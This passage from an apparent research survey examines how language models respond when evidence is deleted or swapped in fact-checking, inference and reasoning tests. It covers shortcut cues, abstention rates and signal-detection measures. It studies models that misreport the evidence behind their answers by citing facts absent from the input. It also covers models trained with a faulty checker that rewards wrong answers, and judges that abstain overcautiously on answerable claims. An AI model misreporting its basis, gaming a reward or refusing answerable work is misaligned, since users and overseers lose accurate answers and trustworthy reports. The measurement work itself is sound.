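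The drop may occur because this training rewards definite correct answers and seldom includes problems without one, though the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the drop itself. In Tülu 3, another family of models, the researchers could isolate the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. That stage lowered average abstention only from 53% to 51% in the small model and from 67% to 66% in the large one. The test procedure may also have contributed to the drop, because it inserted "Final Answer" before the reasoning models' replies, which could discourage them from declining to answer. All these models are now old, so the size of the drop may be different in current ones.

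Deleting the context from the multiple-choice items in the four datasets leaves the options in place, and Balepur and colleagues found that models can get a surprising amount from options alone. *AbstentionBench* counts a direct answer to such an item as a failure to abstain, whether the model inferred the answer from the options or made up a premise.

### What separates an inference from an invention

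Given the shortened Colombiana evidence again, with the added sentence about the director's 2008 film Transporter 3, two models both correctly answer REFUTES. One writes, "The text gives no release year, but the director made this film after one from 2008, so it can't have come out in 2001." The other writes, "The evidence gives the year as 2011."

In the reply about Transporter 3, the model presents its answer as an inference, so a reader can check both the sentence the inference relies on and the conclusion. In the reply about 2011, the model claims to have seen a year that wasn't in its input. The year is correct, but the model misreports the basis for its answer.

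Honesty in this sense doesn't depend on accuracy. The model could easily have been wrong to infer that a school test would ask about trees rather than aluminum, but it made clear that it was guessing at the question, so a reader could give the answer less weight. Stating an assumption works the same way. "If the rolls cost $2 and Tom buys five, he pays $10" is an honest answer to the shortened baker problem, but it would not be honest to answer "The rolls cost $2 and Tom buys five, so he pays $10."

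Inventions are also easier to identify than most unfaithful explanations, because a researcher can compare the explanation with the input without having to find out what happened inside the model. If a model cites a year, an X-ray finding or a price that was not in the input, and doesn't present it as an assumption or a memory, its report of the evidence is false. Deng and colleagues found models making the same kind of error in fact-checking when they cited sentence numbers that didn't exist.

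The comparison shows only that the model misreported its input. If Ben-Levi and colleagues are right about false images, a model may actually have used an invented finding to reach its answer. Its explanation would then describe the steps correctly but be wrong about where the finding came from.

The same model can also infer the missing part under one prompt and invent it under another. The traces in the choices-only experiment treat the question as missing because the prompt said it was. GPT-5.1 reasoned openly from the text when the prompt said that the image was gone, but behaved as if it had the image when the prompt implied one. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the model detects that something is missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tries to train this ability, though the training also leads to some refusals on valid images. Fact-checking tests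 with deleted evidence don't announce the deletion either, so a model that would reason openly about a gap it had been told of may still invent something to fill it. Researchers who record only the labels can't tell whether the model inferred the missing evidence or invented it.

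## Shortcut cues in the remaining input, and whether the full-input model relies on them

A model that neither remembers the deleted fact nor fills it in can still keep its label if the remaining text contains a shortcut cue. Researchers have found many such cues, mostly by training models on inputs without the evidence. But a model that could use a cue may not rely on it when given the complete input, and step 5 of the argument would then fail.

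### Predicting labels from half of the input

Many early experiments used natural language inference (NLI), a task much like fact-checking. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The premise corresponds to the evidence and the hypothesis to the claim.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained classifiers on the hypotheses of ten NLI datasets without the premises. On SNLI, whose premises are image captions, the classifier labeled 69% of test items correctly, compared with 34% for a baseline that always chose the most common label. On MNLI, a successor that draws on more kinds of text, it scored 55.5% against the baseline's 35.5%. The classifiers beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets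 and did no better on the other four.

The cues in SNLI probably come from how people wrote it. Workers saw a caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and they may have used the same few words whenever they needed a contradiction.

FEVER has a similar weakness. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained BERT on the claims alone, and it labelled 61.7% of claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports 61.5% for RoBERTa without the evidence and 88.9% with it. Negation was one strong cue. In the training claims, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" and 87% of those of "refused to" came with the label REFUTES. Schuster and colleagues attribute these cues to the way annotators altered true claims to make false ones.

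General knowledge could also help a model that has only the claim. The researchers estimated how much by training a simpler classifier twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of its accuracy came from patterns in the dataset. That may not be true of BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia and encodes far more knowledge than those word representations.

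Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, came closer to a removal test because they withdrew evidence from models that had learned to use it. They gave BERT and two simpler models political claims, each with the top ten snippets from a web search, and then removed the snippets one by one. The simpler models' scores fell quickly, while BERT's hardly fell even when no snippets were left.

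However, the snippets had added little to BERT's score in the first place. On claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which grades truth on six levels, its macro F1 was 0.292 when trained on claims and snippets and 0.282 when trained on claims alone. The snippets were whatever the search engine returned, and nobody had judged them essential. The flat curve therefore shows that BERT made little use of the snippets, but not that it kept correct labels it should have given up. A version of BERT given only the snippets scored higher than both, at 0.359. Hansen and colleagues infer that search results for true and false claims differ in some way that reveals the label, so the evidence can contain shortcuts too.

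Words the model itself has written can also contain cues. In *Challenging the Explanation Based on Preceding Tokens*, Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had models continue prompts such as one about a student at Einstein's lecture, where the continuation was "he learned the theory of relativity". They then replaced Einstein with an unknown person named Lily but kept "he learned the theory of". "Relativity" was still more probable after those words than after the paraphrase "he studied the principle of". Across their prompts, the original wording raised the log-odds of the original answer by 2.24 on average for LLaMA 2-7B, multiplying the odds by about nine.

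That is a bias towards the old answer, but usually a weak one in absolute terms. After the paraphrase, the log-odds lay between −9 and −3. From the middle of that range, a rise of 2.24 lifts the probability from about 0.2% to 2.3%, so the model would still rarely give the old answer. "The theory of" is also a natural lead-in to "relativity", so the words may not be as irrelevant as the paper assumes. For a small DeepSeek model, the original wording helped in 58.8% of cases and slightly hurt in the rest. The reported percentages are all consistent with a sample of only 17 prompts. Still, when researchers delete evidence partway through a conversation, the model's own earlier wording may favour its earlier answer.

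### A model trained on half the input is a different model

A hypothesis-only classifier can use only the cues in the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare it to a person who must learn a task from examples that lack the relevant context, and so has to learn to cheat. Someone given the complete examples may learn to do the task properly, even though they could cheat in the same ways.

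Srikanth and Rudinger tested this on RoBERTa. On SNLI it scored 70% when trained on hypotheses alone and 91% when trained on complete pairs. They then selected items that either the hypothesis-only model or a crude word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were likely to contain cues. For 300 of these items, they rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct, and left the hypothesis unchanged. For example, one hypothesis was that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicts this, because she walks an ox through a green field. In the new premise the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true.

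The full-input model gave the new label for about 73% of the items. If it had used only the hypothesis, it would have kept its old label and been wrong. The table shows its accuracy for each change, with 50 items in each group.

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
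| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

On another 300 items, from a related dataset about whether a new fact strengthens or weakens a conclusion, the model answered about 75% correctly.

Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that the model learned to use the context, and for most items it clearly did. But they say accuracy was consistently above 70%, when it was only 42% for items that changed from neutral to entailment. Average accuracy was also well below the model's usual 91%. Cues in the hypothesis may have caused some of these errors, but the rewritten items may also be harder, and a second annotator did not always agree with the new labels.

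The claim-only study of FEVER included a similar test, with a much less favourable result. For each of 239 pairs of claim and evidence, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that stated a contrary fact. In one original pair, both the claim and the evidence describe Tim Roth as an English actor, and in the new pair both describe him as American. Each claim has opposite labels with the two pieces of evidence, so the claim alone doesn't help predict the label. BERT, which had the evidence this time, scored 86.2% on ordinary supported and refuted claims but 58.3% on the new combinations.

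This is some of the best evidence for step 5, since it concerns a full-input model given complete evidence. It doesn't show that BERT ignored the evidence altogether. Each original pair yields three new ones, and a model that classified the original correctly from the claim alone would get exactly one of the three right. BERT scored well above a third, apparently on the new pairs only. The new texts also contain falsehoods about real people, so what BERT had learned about Tim Roth may have caused its errors as much as the wording did. Together, the two studies suggest that a full-input model may use both the evidence and the cues, in proportions that depend on the dataset and the model.

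A baseline that fails can also mislead. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a version of SNLI that requires no reasoning. They made three copies of each item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance because it sees the same hypothesis with every label, but a full-input model can score 100% by reading the label from the premise.

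A premise-only model would reveal that trick, so they built another dataset in which neither the premise nor the hypothesis alone predicts the label. Each contains a code word, and only the combination identifies the label. For example, A in the premise means entailment if B is in the hypothesis but contradiction if F is. A model given both can again label every example correctly without using the meaning of the sentences.

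Real data contain milder cases. BERT labelled 70.1% of SNLI items correctly from the hypothesis alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a net gain equal to 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. One of these items had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", and the added noun was "camera". The noun doesn't contradict the hypothesis, but captions that mention a camera often describe people smiling at it.

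In removal tests, the remaining evidence and the claim can together form a cue that neither contains alone, such as word overlap. A claim-only baseline can't detect word overlap, but this overlap may explain some of the labels that the SufficientFacts models kept after only part of the evidence was removed.

### Why shortening the full-input model's text is ambiguous too

The obvious remedy is to shorten the input without changing the model, as removal tests do. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) call this the naive solution in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. If a model has learned only from complete premise-hypothesis pairs, a hypothesis alone is unlike anything in its training, so its answer may reflect how it reacts to unfamiliar input rather than what it normally relies on.

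The two methods can give very different results, as they do on FEVER. A model trained on claims alone gets more than 60% of the labels right, but the full-input models in the SufficientFacts experiment gave a verdict for fewer than 4% of FEVER claims when they had no evidence. Those models may have ignored the cues in the claims, or they may have used them when evidence was present and learned to answer NEI whenever the evidence field looked empty. Instructions create the same ambiguity, since GPT-5.1 did worse without images when it was told they were missing than when it wasn't.

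Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, found that large language models often cope no better with damaged text, even though they have seen many kinds of it in training. They tested eight large language models on NLI items from which they had deleted whole classes of words, such as all nouns. Without nouns, Muse Glimmer 30B gave one and the same answer to 96–99% of the items in three of the datasets. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 87% of MNLI items, up from 52% with the complete text.

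A habit like this can be mistaken for a failure to notice that the evidence is insufficient. Suppose a model labels 50 claims REFUTES and 50 SUPPORTS, and after the deletion answers REFUTES for 96% of each group. It has kept 48 of its REFUTES labels and changed 48 of its SUPPORTS labels. Because of this one preference for REFUTES, a researcher who tested only the first group would conclude that the model ignores its evidence, while one who tested only the second would conclude that the model is highly sensitive to it.

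Talman and Chatzikyriakidis correct for this by subtracting from each answer's score its average over all items, so that only differences between items remain. They then calculate how much of a model's advantage over chance survives:

R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) ÷ (accuracy before deletion − chance).

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on MNLI, R is 22 before the correction and 49 after it, so the model had more information about the right label than its answers showed. The correction needs the probabilities of the individual answers, which some companies don't provide, and it can't remove distortions that vary from item to item.

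### Replacing the evidence instead of deleting it

Elazar and colleagues propose a test that replaces the premise with one from another, randomly chosen item instead of leaving it blank. For example, "The dog barked" might replace "The other men shuffled". The new premise has no bearing on the hypothesis, so a model that uses it should answer "neutral". The researchers include only items to which the model first gave a label other than "neutral". They define the model's attentiveness as the share of these labels that change after the swap.

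The method works only if the new pair is unrelated. When the researchers checked 50 new pairs from each of ten datasets, the expected label was right for 92–100% of them. They left out SNLI, where it was right for only 70%. Its captions describe so many similar scenes that two of them may seem to be about the same man or woman.

Attentiveness turned out to depend heavily on the dataset. On RTE, a small NLI dataset, the trained models changed their label 97–100% of the time. On MNLI, they did so only 47–82% of the time, so they often kept a verdict on a hypothesis whose premise had nothing to do with it. The partial-input baselines predicted this badly. On the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD 2.0, a model without the proper passage scored as high as 98.5%, but the full-input models changed their answers about 98% of the time when the passage changed. (That baseline may have been unusually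 easy, because the researchers had planted the right answer in an unrelated passage.)

GPT-3's results on MNLI were more puzzling. With nine solved examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 53.7% to 77.4%, but its attentiveness fell from 92.9% to 62.0%. It may have learned the dataset's cues from the examples. Or it may have answered "neutral" too often without them, which would have lowered its accuracy and inflated its score on the swap test.

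Replacing the premise can still give the model unfamiliar input, because MNLI's annotators wrote their neutral hypotheses about the premise they were shown, and a random premise is usually about something else. When the researchers added random pairs to T5-large's training, its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7% while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The model may have needed only to learn how to handle an unrelated premise. Elazar and colleagues also point out that a model that only looks for shared words could score almost perfectly on their test, since random pairs share few. The SufficientFacts experiment made this shortcut harder to use by swapping in the evidence with the greatest word overlap.

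*Context or Knowledge* (2026) gives another reason to replace evidence rather than delete it. Models read a document, such as one stating that the capital of France is Tokyo, and answered a question from it. The researchers then altered the models' internal record of the document. When they deleted the record and asked Qwen3-32B to repeat the document, it reconstructed the document from its own answer in 26.2% of cases. When they replaced the record with that of a document about an unrelated fact, the models always quoted the new document.

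For the Colombiana claim, a researcher could delete the year, swap in FEVER's sentence about the founding of Pink Floyd, or change 2011 to 2001. The table shows how three imaginary models would respond.

| Evidence | Model that reads the year and doesn't know the film | Model that reads the year and falls back on memory | Model that refutes any claim with an exact date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
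| Complete | REFUTES | REFUTES | REFUTES |
| Year deleted | NEI | REFUTES | REFUTES |
| Pink Floyd sentence instead | NEI | REFUTES | REFUTES |
| Year changed to 2001 | SUPPORTS | SUPPORTS | REFUTES |

Deletion and the random swap both identify the model that has no memorized information about the film, but neither can distinguish the model that falls back on memory from the one that uses the shortcut. Changing the year can, but it takes more work because somebody has to write the new evidence and check the new label. It also can't distinguish a model that uses the shortcut from one that answers from memory even when the text contradicts that memory. To do that, the researcher would have to change the claim as well.

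*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) suggests that the middle column realistically describes recent models. It tested three models, including GPT-5.6, on recording certain attributes from texts about named people. When the text conflicted with what the models had memorized about a person, they never answered from memory, and they did so less than 0.1% of the time even when given an explicit incentive. When the text didn't contain the information, they systematically relied on memory.

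For these models, step 5 is false. A researcher who tested them only on the insufficient texts would conclude that they ignore what they read, even though they followed the text whenever it contained the relevant information. The result may not extend to tasks harder than reading an attribute from the text. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, leading models of the time often missed small changes to familiar problems, where the text also conflicted with what they remembered.

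The same study found that all three models often inferred a person's gender from the name, although the instructions told them to abstain when the text didn't state it. They did this with the names of invented people too, so the cue doesn't depend on memory of particular people.

### Removing the shortcut

A researcher who suspects a particular shortcut can delete its cue and keep the evidence. If the model then answers wrongly, it needed the shortcut even when it had the full input. The test shows this without extrapolating from an input that lacks the evidence. To test the calendar-date rule, the researcher could change the claim to "Colombiana was released in 2001". The evidence refutes this claim just as clearly, but the claim no longer contains an exact date, so the rule no longer gives REFUTES.

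Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, use this test on maths and programming problems. In one setting, the prompt begins with the correct answer and attributes it to a Stanford professor. If the model is right with this hint and wrong without it, they classify its response as shortcut reasoning. In another, they train models on problems where the answer also appears as the question number, and later remove the number. In a third, they train a model with a faulty checker that accepts any multiple of five as well as the right answer. In this third setting, they leave the prompt unchanged and re-mark the same responses with a correct checker.

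In the responses the researchers classified as shortcuts, the model tended to be confident of its final answer early in its written reasoning, while in other responses its confidence grew step by step. They measured this by how far the model's probabilities had concentrated on a few possible answers after each step. For a small Qwen model on maths problems, the measure separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.784 for the professor's hint and 0.874 for the hidden one, where 0.5 is chance. The values were lower on programming problems, at 0.637 and 0.774.

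The classification behind these figures can go wrong in both directions. If a model ignores the hint but solves a given problem only half the time, half of its correct answers with the hint would be wrong on a second attempt without it, and would be counted as shortcuts by chance. A model that copied the professor's answer but could have solved the problem itself would be counted as reasoning faithfully, because it is still right when the hint is removed. This is the problem of two sufficient sources again, since removing the shortcut makes no difference when the model can reach the answer without it. The test is better at showing that a model needed a shortcut than at showing that it didn't use one.

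Answer options can also serve as a shortcut, although Balepur and colleagues warn that a model that succeeds with the options alone isn't necessarily using a shallow strategy. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed the options from a test about what characters in a story believe. Models that reason before answering improved substantially, apparently because they had been looking for arguments to fit an option. Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 0.557 to 0.510. This small drop could mean that it had relied on the options, or only that it could no longer pick the right one by luck.

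*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) also used questions about beliefs, and removed both the evidence and the source of a suspected shortcut. A question might ask where Ann thinks Ben thinks the key is, and a model taking the shortcut might instead answer where Ann herself thinks it is. The researchers hid one paragraph at a time and recorded how much the probability of the model's answer fell.

When the answer was correct, hiding the paragraph that decided it lowered the answer's log-probability by 16.7 for a Gemma model and 12.1 for Qwen3. Even the smaller drop made the answer about 180,000 times less probable. Hiding random paragraphs made almost no difference (0.06 and 0.02), so missing text cannot by itself explain the drop. When the answer was wrong but fitted a simpler question, hiding the deciding paragraph changed the answer's log-probability by only 0.01 and 0.13. In 81% and 90% of those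 cases, hiding the paragraph that answered the simpler question had the largest effect, so the models were usually relying on evidence for the wrong question.

The word-deletion study by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis is the broadest test of shortcuts in recent models, because it removes the evidence in one condition and the suspected cues in another. For example, the premise might be "The museum opened a second building in May" and the hypothesis "The museum did not open a new building". Without nouns, the hypothesis becomes "The did not open a new". A reader can no longer tell what it is about, but "not" still suggests a contradiction. If only nouns and verbs remain, the hypothesis becomes "museum did open building", which shows the topic but no longer contains the cue "not".

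When the nouns were missing, the seven models that answered directly kept 36–70% of their advantage over chance on MNLI. On ANLI, whose annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models, these models kept 14–29%. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, differed less between the two datasets, keeping 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI.

MNLI is old and public, so memorization could explain part of the difference. The researchers therefore had two other language models write new items from texts published after 1 September 2026. Of the items that passed a human check, 168 imitated MNLI's style and 148 avoided its best-known cues. The table shows how much of their advantage over chance the models kept, as a range across models. The researchers ran Grok 4.7 only on the test without nouns.

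| Deleted words | New items in MNLI's style | New items without the known cues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

When nouns were deleted, every model kept more of its performance on the items in MNLI's style than on the items without the cues. When words such as "not" were deleted instead, every model tested kept more on the items without the cues. Neither a general ability to cope with damaged text nor memory of the items can explain this reversal. The comparison is imperfect because the hypotheses without cues were longer and a single person had checked most of the items.

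Shortcut cues don't explain every case in which a model keeps its answer after evidence is removed. Six models were tested on BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions. Without any evidence, they kept 64–89% of their advantage over chance, measured by how well their scores separated the two answers. A classifier trained on the questions alone found no useful cues, and the researchers think the models had mostly learned the answers in training.

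The new items also limit what step 5 can establish. Given the complete text, all eight models correctly labelled 93–98% of these items, which lack the known cues, so they can draw the inference when the necessary words are present. It is harder to tell whether they do so on complete MNLI-style items, because there the cue and the inference lead to the same label. To find out, researchers would have to rewrite those items so that the cue and the inference lead to different labels, as Srikanth and Rudinger did for RoBERTa.

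## Declaring evidence missing when nothing relevant was removed

The six-step argument concerns a model that keeps its answer when it should change it. A simpler argument is available for false insufficiency. If a model switches from REFUTES to NEI after a researcher deletes the irrelevant words "French action" from the Colombiana evidence, its verdict seems to have depended on those words.

In one way, a changed answer is better evidence than a kept one. A model that keeps its answer may still have used the deleted text, because a second source could have led to the same label. If the model changes its answer, something about the edit made a difference, provided that the model would have repeated its first answer when asked again. But besides removing a fact, a deletion shortens the text, may leave it reading oddly, and can take away a detail that only a very careful reader would want.

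### Four explanations for the same error

The model may have relied on an irrelevant feature. If most training claims about French films were false, it could have learned to treat "French" as a sign of REFUTES, and deleting the word would then remove the basis for its verdict. This is the only one of the four explanations in which the model used a shortcut on the full input.

The model may instead have reacted to damaged or unfamiliar text. The shortened Colombiana sentence reads normally, but other deletions leave very little evidence, and a model may have learned in training that very short evidence usually has the label NEI. Deleting any other phrase of the same length would then have the same effect. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis saw an extreme form of this reaction in models that gave almost every item the same answer after the nouns were removed.

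Some models tend to abstain. If a model barely favored REFUTES over NEI when given the complete sentence, almost any change to the sentence could switch its answer to NEI.

Alternatively, the model may apply a stricter standard than the annotators. Several films could share the title Colombiana, so a strict reader might want "French action" as a sign that the claim and the evidence are about the same film, even though the annotators would call the phrase irrelevant.

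These explanations predict different patterns across many deletions.

| Explanation | When the model answers NEI | What should bring the verdict back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliance on an irrelevant feature | When that feature is missing | Restoring the feature |
| Reaction to damaged or unfamiliar text | After any deletion that leaves the text short or odd | Rewriting the text so that it reads normally |
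| Inclination to abstain | After many kinds of deletion, and often without one | A prompt that makes NEI less attractive |
| Stricter standard | When the text leaves a gap that annotators overlook | Adding the fact that closes the gap |

A single switch to NEI fits all four explanations, so the 28 SufficientFacts cases in which all three models made this error don't by themselves show that the models used irrelevant features.

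### Noticing a gap and being willing to report it

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, can separate how well a model detects missing evidence from how readily it answers "not enough information" (NEI). Let H be the rate of NEI answers after essential deletions, where they are correct, and F the rate after irrelevant deletions, where they are errors. The theory assumes that a model produces an internal score for how incomplete the evidence is and answers NEI when the score exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that the scores for each type of deletion follow a bell curve, with the same width for both types but a higher average for essential deletions.

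The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 0.5 gives 0, and 0.84 gives about 1, meaning one standard deviation above the middle. The two measures are

discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

Discrimination is the distance between the two averages, so it is 0 for a model that can't tell the two kinds of deletion apart. The criterion is the position of the threshold. It is positive for a model reluctant to report missing evidence and negative for one that reports it readily. The table gives worked examples for two imaginary models.

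| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H, "missing" after essential deletions | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| F, "missing" after irrelevant deletions | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| z(H) | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| z(F) | −1.28 | −0.50 |
| Discrimination | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Criterion | 0.51 | −0.25 |

Models A and B both have a discrimination of about 1.5, so they are about equally good at telling whether the removed evidence mattered, but B abstains more readily. B makes three times as many false insufficiency errors, so a researcher who looked only at F would call it brittle. A researcher who looked only at H would say that A often fails to detect missing evidence. A model with B's H of 0.84 and A's F of 0.10 would have a discrimination of 2.3 and would be better at the task than either.

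The criterion doesn't show why a model abstains readily, since either a general inclination to abstain or a strict standard of proof can lower it. The measures also depend on the bell-curve assumption, and they need an adjustment when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite.

### What an "Unknown" option does

A model can report that information is missing even when nothing has been removed. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave models logic problems whose facts determine whether a conclusion is true or false. The problems came from FLD, a computer-generated dataset, and FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language. The models first chose between "True" and "False", then did the same problems with "Unknown" as a third option. (The paper's current version tests models from 2026.)

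Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the problems. Ling and colleagues call this Abstention Inflation. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the accuracy on the problems that a model still answered "True" or "False".

| Model and dataset | Correct with two options | Correct with "Unknown" added | Chose "Unknown" | Correct when it gave a verdict |
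| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 93% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 94% |

To find out whether the models could have answered the problems that had led to "Unknown", the researchers removed that option again. The models then got about 66% of these problems right, where guessing would give 50%. If a model either can solve a problem or guesses, and a is the share it can solve, then a + (1 − a)/2 = 0.66, so a is 0.32. On that assumption, the models could have solved only about a third of the problems on which they had abstained.

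The same 66% could also come from a model that was about 66% sure of every answer. Such a model might reasonably abstain if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, only 52.5% of the answers were correct after the option was removed, so the model had apparently known very few of them. In all six rows of the table, the models were more accurate on the problems they chose to answer than they had been on the full set, so they abstained partly on problems they were likely to get wrong.

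Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that an extra option can trigger abstention whatever it is called. But a third option in a true-or-false logic problem almost has to mean "undecided", so the models may have inferred its purpose. On ordinary four-option exam questions, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. Exam questions normally have an answer, while FLD and FOLIO include problems whose correct label is "Unknown", so a model may have good reason to give that option more weight in logic problems.

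The researchers also argue that the models reach the correct answer internally and replace it late in processing. A language model processes text in a series of layers. The researchers converted the state of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, after each of its 33 layers into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Adding the "Unknown" option made that answer sharply more probable only in the last eight layers. At the final layer, the log-probability of "Unknown" rose by 11.7 in a version trained on examples of following instructions, 5.4 in the version without further training, and 0.6 in a version trained by reinforcement learning.

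This shows when "Unknown" becomes likely, but not that an earlier layer contained the correct answer. The test did not check the intermediate layers for "True" or "False", and Ling and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the preserved answer indirectly. Some rise in the likelihood of "Unknown" is also unsurprising, since only one of the two prompts lists it as a possible answer.

The written reasoning gives only weak support. A separate classifier read the models' reasoning on problems where they had abstained. It found the correct conclusion in 40.6% of cases and the opposite conclusion in 37.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

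Despite their inclination to abstain, the models still detected real gaps, choosing "Unknown" on 85.1% of the problems where it was the correct answer. With H at 0.851 and F at 0.345, discrimination is about 1.4 and the criterion about −0.3, close to the values for the imaginary Model B. These figures are rough because they pool three models and two datasets, and because the researchers compared different problems instead of deleting facts from the same ones.

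### A reluctant judge or a strict one

In the AVeriTeC study by Pavlíček and colleagues, when the packets contained the annotated evidence, the 27B judge was right on 156 of 300 claims and the 9B judge on 186. The 27B judge did worse mainly because it answered NEI more often, including on 59 of the 105 supported claims.

One of these claims was that two named men who threw bacon at a mosque had been sentenced to eight months in jail. The evidence reported that a pair had thrown bacon at a man and each received eight months, but didn't name them. The 9B judge answered "supported" and called the missing names "a minor gap". The 27B judge answered NEI because no passage connected those names with the event.

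Both judges had instructions to answer "supported" only if the passages established the whole claim. Pavlíček and colleagues recognise that the 27B judge followed them more literally, and a reader who takes every fact from the supplied text should probably agree with it. Its answer counts as false insufficiency only because the annotators accepted that the passage was about the same two men.

The results by label suggest that strictness explains more than this one case. The table adds two judges from other model families.

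| Judge | Supported claims correct, of 105 | Refuted claims correct, of 105 | NEI claims correct, of 45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72 | 74 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44 | 73 | 38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 76 | 36 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 19 | 38 | 42 |

If the 27B judge tended to abstain in general, it should have missed refuted claims too, but it got almost as many of them right as the 9B judge. This may be because the prompt required evidence for every part of a claim for "supported", but only evidence contradicting one part for "refuted". A judge that applied these definitions literally would abstain mostly on supported claims, as the 27B and Gemma judges did. Nemotron did badly on both labels and gave a verdict on only 79 claims, which looks more like a general tendency to abstain. A direct test would be to add the two names to the bacon passage. A strict judge should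 then answer "supported", while one that tends to abstain might still answer NEI.

Signal detection measures can be estimated for the two Qwen judges by treating complete packets as the harmless condition. With complete packets, the 9B judge answered NEI to 60 of the 255 claims whose correct label was not NEI, and the 27B judge to 113. With the annotated evidence withheld, they answered NEI to 257 and 279 of all 300 claims. Discrimination is about 1.8 for the 9B judge and 1.6 for the 27B judge, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The criterion differs much more, at −0.2 for the 9B judge and −0.7 for the 27B judge.

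Pavlíček and colleagues write that the models did not separate the two situations and instead "moved along one scale from deciding often to deciding rarely". The scale describes the difference between the judges well, but the claim that they did not separate the situations is too strong, since the 27B judge's rate of NEI answers rose from 44% to 93% when the evidence was removed. The researchers developed the prompt with the 9B model, so a different prompt might bring the 27B judge's threshold closer to the annotators'.

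### Verdicts changed after the model had answered

A system can return NEI even when its model gave another verdict. In their companion paper on where fact-checking errors arise, Pavlíček and colleagues followed 293 claims through a system with a 9B judge. The system returned NEI for 33 claims that annotators had labelled supported or refuted, although the judge had the complete annotated evidence. The judge abstained on 15 of them. On the other 18, it gave a verdict other than NEI, and a rule-based validation program changed that verdict to NEI. Ten of the judge's 18 original verdicts were correct.

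One rule accounted for eight of the changes. When a claim contained a reporting word such as "said", the system prompted the model to check whether the evidence established who had said what, and when. The check was triggered by "declared" in a claim about the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County, and by "states" in a claim that 35% of revenue goes to states. Neither claim was about anybody's statement, and in both cases the check blocked a correct refutation.

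In five other cases the judge's verdict contradicted its own reasoning, as with the Labor Day claim. The program correctly flagged the contradiction, but it could only answer NEI. Taking the label from the judge's assessment of the individual passages would have given the correct answer in all five. A researcher who saw only the system's final output would have attributed all 33 errors to the model's reading of the evidence.

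The judge's own 15 abstentions seem to come partly from strictness. One FEVER claim said that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* was a horror film, and the evidence described it as a science-fiction film. The reference label was REFUTES, but the judge didn't accept the evidence as refuting the claim. A film can belong to both genres, just as a Colombian singer can also be a Canadian citizen, so NEI seems the better answer under the rule that FEVER's annotators were given for the Shakira claim.

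In four other cases, the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical or fabricated news source, and the judge replied that this didn't settle whether the event had happened. That reply is also defensible, though overly cautious. The judge also failed to work out a percentage from two counts in the evidence, which is harder to defend. Claude, another language model, proposed these categories based on the judge's replies, and no independent human reader checked them, so they are only suggestive.

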